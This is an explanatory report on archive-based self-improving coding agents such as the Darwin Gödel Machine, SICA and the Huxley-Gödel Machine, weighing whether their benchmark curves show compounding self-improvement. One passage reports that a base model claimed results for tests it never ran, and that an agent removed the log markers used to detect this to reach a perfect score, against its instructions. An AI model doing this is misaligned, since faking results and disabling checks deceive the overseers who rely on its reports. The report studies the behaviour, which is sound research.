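# What archive-based self-improving agents suggest about compounding capability growth

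## How a self-improving agent with an archive works, and what compounding means

A self-improving coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and applies that ability to its own source code. In archive-based designs, the agent writes a modified version of itself, a benchmark measures how many programming problems the new version can solve, and the system stores that version in an archive. Later rounds can start from any version in the archive. The best score climbs over dozens of rounds. In the best-known case, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a rise from 20% to 50% on a benchmark of real software repairs.

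Forecasters watch these curves because they might be early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains. Progress could then speed up without extra human effort. But a rising score could also come from an ordinary search that finds the easy improvements first and then runs out of them. Telling the two apart requires knowing exactly what improves during a run.

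### Base model and scaffold

A coding agent has two parts, a base model and a scaffold. The base model is a pretrained language model that takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model: prompts that state the job, tools such as a command line and a file editor, memory, and a workflow that determines, for instance, whether the agent attempts a repair once or makes several attempts and keeps the best.

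*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into systems that update the model's weights and systems that change the scaffold, which is the code around the model. Updating the weights is slow but gives stable gains across many tasks, while changing the scaffold is faster and easier to undo. Nearly all archive-based agents are in the second group. They keep the base model frozen and modify themselves by editing the scaffold.

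Such edits can raise a score substantially. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. People wrote both scaffolds, so ordinary engineering can produce a tenfold rise with the same weights. An agent that starts from a deliberately plain scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, can therefore improve a lot through known techniques before it needs to discover anything new.

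### One iteration

The details differ from system to system, but a typical iteration has five steps.

1. *Choose a parent.* The system draws an agent from the archive, usually at random but with better odds for high scorers. Some systems also favor agents that have few children so far.
2. *Read its failures.* A language model goes through the logs of the benchmark tasks that the parent attempted and proposes one change. It might propose an editing tool that replaces a single string, where the old tool overwrote the whole file.
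3. *Edit the code.* An agent carries out the proposal in a copy of the parent's code.
4. *Test the child.* A cheap check comes first, to see whether the child still runs and can still edit files. If it passes, it attempts a larger set of benchmark tasks.
5. *Store it.* A working child enters the archive with its score. The system discards a broken one.

The agent that writes the modification is the meta agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent is its own meta agent, so a version created in one round may write the code for a version in the next. Other designs keep one meta agent fixed for the whole run, so it doesn't improve as the other agents do. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly self-referential, since Zhang and colleagues set rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive that the agent cannot change.

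### From proof to testing

The idea that self-improvement could compound is much older than these agents. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and treats it as a question about growth rates, namely how much further a mind improves when it uses its gains to improve itself.

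Good offered no mechanism. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as data that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the user, who had to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules.

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced the human judge with mathematical proof. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, which is a formal statement of what counts as success. It then searches for a rewrite of its own code and a proof that switching to it now yields higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. The machine switches only if it finds such a proof.

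Leaving the program as it is includes the option of continuing to search for a better rewrite, so the machine never accepts a change when a longer search would be worth more, and it cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The utility function covers the machine's whole remaining life, so the benefit of a rewrite that does nothing for the present task but improves later rewrites counts in full.

However, the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory. For agents built on language models, that means practically all improvements. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a tool that runs tests may help one agent and confuse another. No one can derive from axioms which will happen, so they kept the self-rewriting but tested changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

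The exchange gives up both properties. A search guided by measured scores can get stuck, and a score on today's tasks doesn't measure how well the child agent would produce later versions. The archive addresses only the first problem.

### Why the archive keeps weak agents

A loop that keeps only the best agent and discards the rest can miss good designs that are reachable only through worse ones. For example, a new workflow can lower the score until a later change fixes the tool it relies on.

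Researchers working on evolutionary algorithms encountered this problem before those working on language models did. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm, which divides the possible designs into cells by their features and keeps the best design found in each cell, even if it performs worse than designs in other cells. On complex problems, it often finds better designs than a search that selects only for performance. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) provides evidence that the intermediate designs are responsible for this advantage. Across many runs with simulated robots, the diversity and quality of a robot's ancestors predicted how good the search's final result was.

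There is less evidence for coding agents because each run costs much more. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on software repairs, the best agent's ancestors include two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both versions, and the best agent's lineage with them. We can't tell from a single family tree what the run would have produced instead.

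An archive also helps in systems that don't improve themselves. In the 2020 study, a fixed procedure, not the robots, designed the robots' offspring. When an agent with an archive outperforms one without, this is good evidence that broad search is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the agents became better at improving agents.

### How the benchmarks score an agent

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a reported bug that human programmers have already fixed. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it must edit the files without seeing the tests. One set of tests checks that the bug is gone, and another checks that the edit has broken nothing else. A task counts as solved only if both sets pass, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 candidate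 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and removed 68.3% of the tasks.

SWE-bench Verified still contains many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had material flaws, such as tests that demand a function name the description never mentions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so an agent that had not seen the tasks or their solutions in training would struggle to score much above 84%. However, every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions from its training data. This distorts comparisons between models more than comparisons within one run, because parent and child agents use the same frozen model and so have the same memorized details, though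 a better scaffold may draw out more of them.

Polyglot is a set of 225 short exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The developer of Aider, an open-source coding assistant, built the benchmark by having seven models attempt 697 exercises and keeping those that at most three of them solved, so that the scores of the leading models of the day would be spread between about 5% and 50% (Aider, 2024). Models normally get two attempts, with the test errors shown after the first, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one, so their scores are not directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

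In both benchmarks, the agent works on problems that someone else has specified. No task requires it to find out what is wrong with an agent and improve that agent.

### Four curves that start alike

Compounding is growth in which each gain raises the size or speed of the next gains. The table shows four ways an invented quantity, such as the number of tasks an agent solves per hour, could grow from a starting level of 100. A percentage score would not work here because it cannot exceed 100. All four curves gain 10 in the first iteration. After that, the constant curve adds 10 per iteration, the shrinking curve adds 80% of its previous gain, and the exponential curve grows by 10%. For the curve in the last column, the growth rate rises from 10% to 12%, then 14%, and so on.

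| Iteration | Constant gains | Shrinking gains | Exponential growth | Rising growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 118 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 130 | 124 | 133 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 134 | 161 | 192 |
| 10 | 200 | 145 | 259 | 563 |

After two iterations, the highest and lowest curves are only five points apart, a difference that modest measurement noise would hide. After ten, the curve with shrinking gains is close to its ceiling of 150, while the curve with the rising rate has more than quintupled. Exponential growth already compounds, as a savings account does, but people who talk of an explosion usually mean growth at a rising rate, where each doubling takes less time than the one before.

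The shape of the curve also depends on the horizontal axis. If each iteration costs 10% more than the last, the exponential curve becomes a straight line when plotted against money spent.

### The test for compounding

An agent's task score, its skill at modifying code and its base model could all improve over a run. The benchmark measures only the task score, which is the share of benchmark problems the agent solves. Skill at modifying code is the ability to diagnose a weakness in an agent, choose a worthwhile change and make it without breaking anything. The base model limits both the score and this skill, and in nearly all these experiments it does not change.

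Zhang and colleagues say a key assumption is that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. The argument for this is that self-modification is also a coding task. But the benchmarks don't test how well an agent chooses what to change, which may well be the harder part.

A rising score cannot settle the matter, because a fixed improver can also raise a score for a long time. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, define the improver as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, and they hold that a series of stronger agents does not establish a stronger improver. What is needed is a comparison from a common start. Take one agent A and a fixed budget. Let an early improver work on A and record the gain, then let a later improver work on an identical copy of A with the same budget:

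gain(improver) = score of the agent it produces from A − score of A

difference = gain(later improver) − gain(early improver)

If the later version gains more than the early one from the same starting agent, and the difference is larger than chance would produce, the later version is better at improving. Achieving the same gain for less money would also count. Without a common start, the later version may end higher merely because it began with a stronger agent, or gain less because its predecessors had already made the easy changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the later version's own gain must be positive, since otherwise it may only be doing less damage than the early one.

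Passing the test does not guarantee that growth will accelerate. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with a system named MetaRSI-v1 in which a revised improver added 7.2 points in its round, while the original added 4.9 from the same starting system with the same budget. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively. Yet the gain per round fell on both paths, and the figures leave out the resources used to revise the improver. The improvers were getting better, but further gains were getting harder to find. Economists summarize the balance between these two effects in a number called the returns to research effort. For growth to accelerate, improvers have to get better faster than gains get harder to find, generation after generation.

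Few researchers have run even the single comparison. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement, found four studies, 15% of its sample, that compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting points with the same budget. Another seven compared an evolving improver with a frozen one over a whole run. That design can show that letting the improver change is useful, but the two improvers soon work on different agents, so it cannot show which would improve the same agent more.

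## The improvement curve of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Comparisons of improvers are rare, so forecasters mostly rely on rising curves. The best known comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025. Its best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 30 points over 80 iterations, with about two thirds of the gain achieved by the 24th agent. The final agent did about as well as one that people had already built on the same base model. To interpret this curve, we need to know how little the starting agent could do and how much of the procedure the designers had fixed in advance.

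### The starting agent and the diagnosis step

The starting agent has two tools: one runs shell commands, and the other views, creates and edits files. The file tool can only display a file in full, and its edit command replaces the entire contents. To correct one line in a thousand-line file, the agent must either reproduce the other 999 lines exactly or use shell commands instead. It makes one attempt at each task and submits the result, even if the result is empty.

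On SWE-bench, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solves the tasks and writes the modifications. On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini solves the tasks, which allows faster runs, while Claude still writes the modifications. A rising Polyglot score is therefore weaker evidence of better self-modification than a rising SWE-bench score, because task-solving and self-modification share a scaffold but not a base model.

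A separate model, OpenAI's o1, decides what the agent should change about itself. It receives the agent's source code, the log of one task the agent failed, the code change the agent proposed for that task, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 is instructed to plan one change that would improve the agent's coding in general, not just on this task. Its prompt also includes advice from the designers, for example that tools should work in any repository. o1 writes the plan as a feature request, and the agent implements it in its own code without seeing the failure that prompted it. Much of the judgment about what to improve therefore comes from o1 and its prompt, which don't change during the run.

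The designers sometimes set the direction themselves. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) reanalyzed the released logs and describes three ready-made goals in the SWE-bench runs: to stop producing empty patches, to cope with stochasticity (the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next), and to handle conversations that exceed the base model's context length (the amount of text it can take in at once). The system tried the goals that applied to a parent in turn, each with a 25% chance of replacing the diagnosis. A parent with all three problems therefore received a ready-made goal 58% of the time.

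### Testing and admission

Running all 500 SWE-bench tasks after every modification would cost too much, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages. A child first attempts 10 tasks. If it passes that check, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. Testing on Polyglot has two stages, of 10 and 50 tasks.

As a result, the points on the SWE-bench curve don't all come from the same test. The 60-task set has 35 tasks from Django, a web framework, and 25 from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The 200-task set has 153 from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy, an astronomy library. Sphinx makes up 42% of the smaller set but only 12.5% of the larger one, so an agent's score can change when it moves from one to the other. The run uses no tasks from the other nine projects in the benchmark.

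About half of the attempts on SWE-bench produced a child that could still edit code, which is the only requirement for entering the archive. Nearly all the selection therefore happens when the system chooses parents.

### Choosing a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight that depends on its score, written as a fraction, and on how many working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

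The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at a score of 50%. The constant 10 controls how steeply it rises. The second factor is larger for agents that the system has explored less. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

Suppose the archive holds only two agents. Agent A scores 50% and has four working children. Agent B scores 40% and has none.

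- A: 0.500 × 1/5 = 0.100
- B: 0.269 × 1 = 0.269

The system picks B 73% of the time, although A is the better coder. If the number of children didn't count, it would pick A 65% of the time. An agent that scores 20% and has no children would have a weight of 0.047, so it could still be picked, but only rarely.

### The shape of the curves

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
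| SWE-bench Verified | up to 200 of 500 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the run | 50 | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 225 | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The two Polyglot rows describe the same pair of agents. The number of tasks solved rose from 7 to 19 on the 50 tasks that guided the run, and from 32 to 69 on the full benchmark. If each agent solved the same number of those 50 tasks in both evaluations, the number solved on the remaining 175 rose from 25 to 50, or from about 14% to 29%. That is a gain of roughly 14 points, against 24 on the tasks used in the run. Most of the improvement was real, but it was smaller than the run's own curve showed. The SWE-bench result has no such check, because the 50.0% comes from tasks that the run used.

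The largest advance on SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues single out is agent 24, which scored 40.5% and had many successful descendants. If agents are numbered in order of creation, the run gained 20.5 points in its first 24 iterations (0.85 per iteration) and 9.5 points in the next 56 (0.17 per iteration), a fivefold slowdown.

Percentages can exaggerate a slowdown near a ceiling, but 50% is well below this benchmark's practical limit. The slowdown also appears in the odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed, which have no upper limit. The odds rose by a factor of 2.7 in the first stretch, from 0.25 to 0.68, and by a factor of 1.5 in the second, from 0.68 to 1.0, even though the second stretch had more than twice as many iterations. Of the four invented curves in the previous section, this looks most like the one with shrinking gains.

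The curve had not flattened. The second of the two dips in the winning lineage came at iteration 56, so the best agent must have appeared after that. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further improvement. A single run with a few large steps can't settle the question, since one more useful edit at iteration 85 would have raised the curve again.

### A human-built agent on the same model

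Zhang and colleagues compared the evolved agent with OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, a coding agent that runs on the same version of Claude. In April 2025 it was the highest-scoring open-source entry that the SWE-bench team had reproduced. On the same 200 tasks, OpenHands solved 102 (51.0%) and the evolved agent solved 100.

This is impressive as automation, because a program that started from a crude scaffold caught up with the work of experienced engineers without human help during the run. It is much weaker evidence for compounding, because the run ended just as the program reached a level that known techniques had already reached with this base model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some proprietary agents scored higher. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored well above Aider, the human-built agent they chose for that benchmark.

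### What the edits changed

Six edits separate the starting agent from the best one on SWE-bench. The last column of the table is inferred from what the code does, not measured.

| Edit | What it does | Could a later edit repeat the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch check | Rejects a patch that is empty or only changes tests, and tries again, up to three attempts in all | No, once such patches are gone |
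| Partial viewing | Displays a chosen range of lines | No |
| String replacement | Replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file alone | No |
| Summaries | Condenses older messages when the conversation gets too long | Only by summarizing better |
| Several candidates | Collects up to three patches, tests each and has a model pick one | Yes, with more candidates at a higher cost |
| Shared history | Shows earlier patches and their test results to the next attempt | In part |

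The first three edits remove defects, and each defect can be removed only once. The last two leave more room for improvement, but generating more candidates helps only if the base model sometimes produces a correct patch and the agent can recognize it. Both conditions depend largely on the base model, which doesn't change.

The defects were also easy to find. Early in the run, o1 diagnosed three different failures, from two projects and two parent agents, and each time proposed letting the editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. Implementing this well was harder. Agents 6 and 24 both received finer-grained editing tools, but agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%. Agent 6 kept the old edit command and added several modes to it, while agent 24 switched to a simple string replacement. The comparison isn't clean, because agent 24 had also inherited partial viewing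 and took the larger test, but it suggests that some of the early gain came from trying the same idea more than once.

People had also done some of the preparatory work. The patch check, the summaries and the several candidate patches closely match the three ready-made goals, although an edit of this kind could also have come from an ordinary diagnosis. The starting codebase already included the function that has a model choose between candidate patches, and the agent built a workflow that used it.

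The Polyglot run produced much the same design. Its best agent makes up to three attempts, passes test results from one to the next, and edits files by line and by string. One of its later edits changed how the new insertion command worked, and another expanded the summary of test results that an earlier edit had introduced. So edits built on earlier edits, but that alone is not compounding.

A separate experiment shows why the code behind a rising score should be checked. The base model sometimes reported results for tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues set the system to eliminate this behavior, which they detected with special markers in the log. After two modifications, one agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, without solving the underlying problem. In the coding runs, the researchers inspected logs and modifications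 by hand and found no solutions tailored to particular hidden tests.

### What a typical edit was worth

The running best shows only the winners of the search. Rong He compared every working child in the SWE-bench run with its parent on the tasks both had attempted. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so individual edits ranged from very helpful to very harmful.

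Diagnosing a failure did little to help the child agent fix it. The logs record in 23 cases whether a child solved the task whose failure had prompted its modification. None did, though about three would have if the choice of failure had made no difference. The edits could still be useful, since o1 was instructed to propose general improvements. But an improver that learned to understand failures better should eventually start fixing the ones it studies, and the logs contain no sign of that.

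Rong He then asked whether selection alone could produce such a curve. In a simulation, edits had an average true effect of zero but varied as widely as the real ones, and the system chose parents and admitted children by its actual rules. Over 2,000 simulated runs, the median highest score was 51%, compared with the observed 50%, and nine in ten runs had a highest score between 37% and 65%. The best agents in these runs are truly better than the starting agent, because the search keeps branching from edits that happened to help. The simulation matches the observed result without any growth in editing skill. But it takes its settings from the same logs, so it shows only that selection is enough to explain the curve, and other explanations could also fit.

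A more direct sign of compounding would be better agents making better edits. In the SWE-bench run, the gain from an edit didn't grow with the parent's score, and if anything it shrank. The average gain also fell by 2.1 points for every 10 generations. However, a strong parent has fewer and probably harder failures left to fix, so its skill at modifying code could have grown even as its gains shrank. Because the parents didn't share a starting point, we can't separate their skill from the difficulty of making further gains.

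### The claims and the fixed parts

The published claims go further than this evidence. In its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, treats the higher benchmark scores as proof that the system "has also gotten better at improving itself." Zhang and colleagues describe the work as a step toward "self-accelerating" AI and end their abstract with a path to "endless innovation." They have some evidence beyond the curve, since a version with a fixed meta agent scored lower.

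"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" also acknowledges that the fixed rules for the archive and for choosing parents may hold back acceleration. The researchers fixed these rules because they expect that letting the run evolve its own search procedure could require exponentially more computing. They see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose its own failures, but o1 does this in the current version. They also accept that the frozen base model limits what the system can achieve. The paper lists rewriting the code that trains the model as future work, and Sakana AI announced the same ambition.

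Jenny Zhang, the first author, has since led a more cautious follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which calls the fixed diagnosis step a bottleneck on the earlier system's capacity for self-improvement. Zhang and her colleagues built a successor that can edit the corresponding step, but they state that even its results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement."

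The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the diagnosis, the search rules and the base model fixed, so the main thing left to compound is how well an agent carries out a plan that o1 has chosen. Part of that skill seemed to improve, since 43% of attempts produced a working agent in the first half of the SWE-bench run and 55% did in the second half. A larger share of working agents speeds up the search, but the share can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 43% can make the search at most about 2.3 times as fast.

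## The curves of other self-improving coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench curve comes from one run with one base model. Other groups have published curves for agents that choose parents differently, learn from different evidence or use newer models. Most of these curves rise, by 2 to more than 40 points. Much of that variation comes from the base model and how crude the first agent was, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to how well a system improves itself.

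### Building on the best agent so far

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reported the curve for its system, SICA, in April 2025, a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared. In SICA, the best agent so far always makes the next modification. It reads the archive of earlier agents and their results, decides on an improvement and writes it into its own code. SICA has no separate model to diagnose failures, as o1 does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the agent itself decides more of what to change.

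"Best" doesn't mean only the highest benchmark score. For each task, the system calculates

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

and halves the result if the agent runs out of time. An edit that makes the agent faster can therefore win without solving any more tasks.

The main run had 15 iterations and used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the Darwin Gödel Machine, plus o3-mini for a reasoning sub-agent. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the scores in percent, from the starting agent onward, were 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51. The score fell several times, including from 44% to 27% at iteration 13, but a plot of the running best would show only a steady climb. The run recovered at the next iteration because the archive still held better agents. The running best gained 21 points in the first four iterations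 and 15 in the other eleven, so this curve also slowed early.

The agent improved less on other tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, its score rose from 65% to 71%, with a low of 54% in between. In a separate run on AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), it started at an average of 76% and barely improved. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini alone averages 83% on the same two benchmarks, so the starting scaffold was worse than no scaffold. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps added by later edits interrupted the model's own reasoning. A scaffold can help a lot when a task requires searching, editing and testing files, but it helps less when the task is to think of one answer.

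The agent also had trouble coming up with new and feasible ideas. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. This is a problem for compounding, which needs a continuing supply of worthwhile changes.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

SICA is built on the assumption that the best agent is also the best parent. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that an agent's own score is a poor guide to its metaproductivity, its potential to lead to good descendants. The paper treats a run as a tree search in which every agent is a node and its modified versions are its children. The system estimates an agent's metaproductivity by pooling the results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

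The system then chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance promising options against untested ones. For each clade, it draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates that gets narrower as results accumulate:

draw ~ Beta(τ × (1 + successes), τ × (1 + failures))

The agent whose clade has the highest draw becomes the parent. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and grows.

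Suppose there are only two clades, one that has solved 24 of 60 tasks and another that has solved 2 of 6. The second has a lower success rate, 33% against 40%, but its true rate could be much higher because it has so few results. It wins the draw about 42% of the time when τ is 1. When only a tenth of the budget remains, τ is 10 and it wins about 31% of the time. The search therefore shifts from exploring uncertain lineages to concentrating on proven ones as the budget runs down.

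The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on at least 10 tasks straight away. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses its budget one evaluation (one agent's attempt at one task) at a time, giving priority to agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent only when the number of evaluations, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. A budget of 800 evaluations therefore allows about 55 agents, averaging about 15 evaluations each.

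Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, giving each the same starting agent and a budget of 800 evaluations. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. The starting agent scored 40.0%, and the best agents scored 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA. SICA broke down after 360 evaluations because its queries no longer fit in the model's context. On Polyglot, with two Qwen3-Coder models in these roles, the starting agent scored 20.3% and the systems reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. The Huxley-Gödel Machine led the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each benchmark.

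A larger run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 evaluations. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% (266 to 307 tasks). That score beat the best human-built agent using the same model on the public leaderboard, so this kind of search can go somewhat beyond the designs people have submitted. The gain was half that of the 60-task run, even though the larger run used slightly more evaluations per task (16, against 13).

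### Learning from more than one failure

A better way to choose parents doesn't improve the edits themselves. In both the Darwin and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an edit usually responds to the log of a single failed task, and a single failure may have many possible causes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree search and use three kinds of edit:

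- *Clonal mutation* works from one failure, as before.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* compares the same agent's logs on different tasks and looks for a weakness that they have in common.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* compares the logs of two agents from different branches on the same task. If one of them solved it, the other works out what helped and writes its own version, without copying the code.

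The logs already exist from ordinary testing, so the comparisons require no extra evaluations.

A simplified model shows why having more than one failure log could help. An agent has 100 features, each either right or wrong, and each task needs five particular features to be right. If a single wrong feature caused a failure, any of the five could be the cause, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. If the same wrong feature caused failures on two tasks, it must be one of the features that both tasks need. On average there are 1 + 4²/99 ≈ 1.16 of these, so a random guess among them is right at least 86% of the time. The model assumes that the two failures share a cause and that the agent recognizes this, neither of which is certain in practice.

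In the experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine both started from the same agent, used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had 200 evaluations and 24 modifications. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine to 78.3%. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%.

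In ablations on Polyglot, the score fell to 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and to 74.6% without hybridization. The variant without hybridization scored slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though it could still compare an agent's own logs and the Huxley-Gödel Machine could not. Either comparing logs helps little without hybridization, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu, Liu and colleagues say the cost of such experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

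The Mendel Gödel Machine is a better improver than the Huxley Gödel Machine, because it got more from the same agent with the same number of evaluations. But people designed its new kinds of edit, and the system doesn't revise them during a run. The improvement also depends on a base model that can work out from logs why an agent failed. Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that a model that is stronger at coding but weaker at general reasoning may improve itself less.

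### Improving without benchmark scores

All these systems use benchmark results to decide which agents to develop further. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that makes this decision without them. In each generation, the agent reads its own source code and a history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements and implements each in a separate copy of the same parent. Scripts check that the seven children still run. The agent compares their code and writes a new version combining the compatible changes. If this version passes a stricter set of checks, it becomes the next parent. ELITE therefore has a single line of descent and no archive.

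The researchers measured performance on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, after each run ended. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the score rose from 60.0% to an average of 85.6% over three runs. They also ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines three times each from the same starting agent, with about 800 evaluations per run, and these averaged 86.7% and 88.3%. The first loop used no benchmark scores, yet it came within three points of the two that depended on them. Most of the gain therefore required no benchmark feedback, and the base model could find suitable changes by reading the agent's code.

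In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined in detail, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, about four fifths of the total gain. Four more accepted updates brought it to 86.7%, with two drops on the way. Before the changes were combined, six of the first seven children, each with one focused improvement, already scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. The seventh scored 3.3%.

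### Runs that gained little or nothing

Some runs failed because the base model was too weak. The Self-Taught Optimizer, a system from 2023, runs a code-improving program on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose over the iterations with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. *RSIGym* (2026) introduces an environment for experiments on self-improvement. In one case study, the much newer Qwen3.8-27B acted as both the researcher and the model to be improved, and achieved no overall gain.

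*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) found the same limit within a single system. One frozen model, a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays text-based games and rewrites both its own scaffold and its strategy for rewriting it, much as Hyperagents can edit its own improvement procedure. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points in four moderately difficult game environments, but didn't rise at all in the hardest, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack. The base model made so little progress there that the rewards provided almost no information to guide the search.

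Other runs gained little even with strong base models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method, Agentic Harness Engineering, from the same starting scaffold as its developers. They ran it on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and a budget of five rounds. When the agent could see test results, the average score rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When it could not, the average fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The researchers attribute the declines to noisy feedback, since the agent had only its own judgment to go by.

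Making five attempts at each task with the original scaffold worked better than evolving the scaffold. Without test results, the model selected the attempt it rated best and scored an average of 72.3%. With test results, at least one of the five attempts succeeded on 82.0% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for the evolving scaffold. This matters because several of the edits that raise scores elsewhere, such as retrying a failed patch or collecting several candidates, are also ways of making more attempts. Five rounds are too few to rule out slower gains, however. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found an exception in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out how unfamiliar games function, revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold by 80%. Those games leave more room for improvement and give more detailed feedback.

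*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) splits such gains by cause. It likewise attributes a large share of them in many settings to extra attempts or to overfitting, meaning changes that help only on the tasks used in the search. Signs of real improvement were clearer on SWE-bench than on the other benchmarks. In four settings, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks.

### Why the curves do not form a trend

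The table lists the main runs. "Base model" means the model that solves the tasks, and the last column gives the gain as a share of the tasks the starting agent failed.

| System | Base model | Length of run | Tasks | Start | Best or final | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 iterations | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% |
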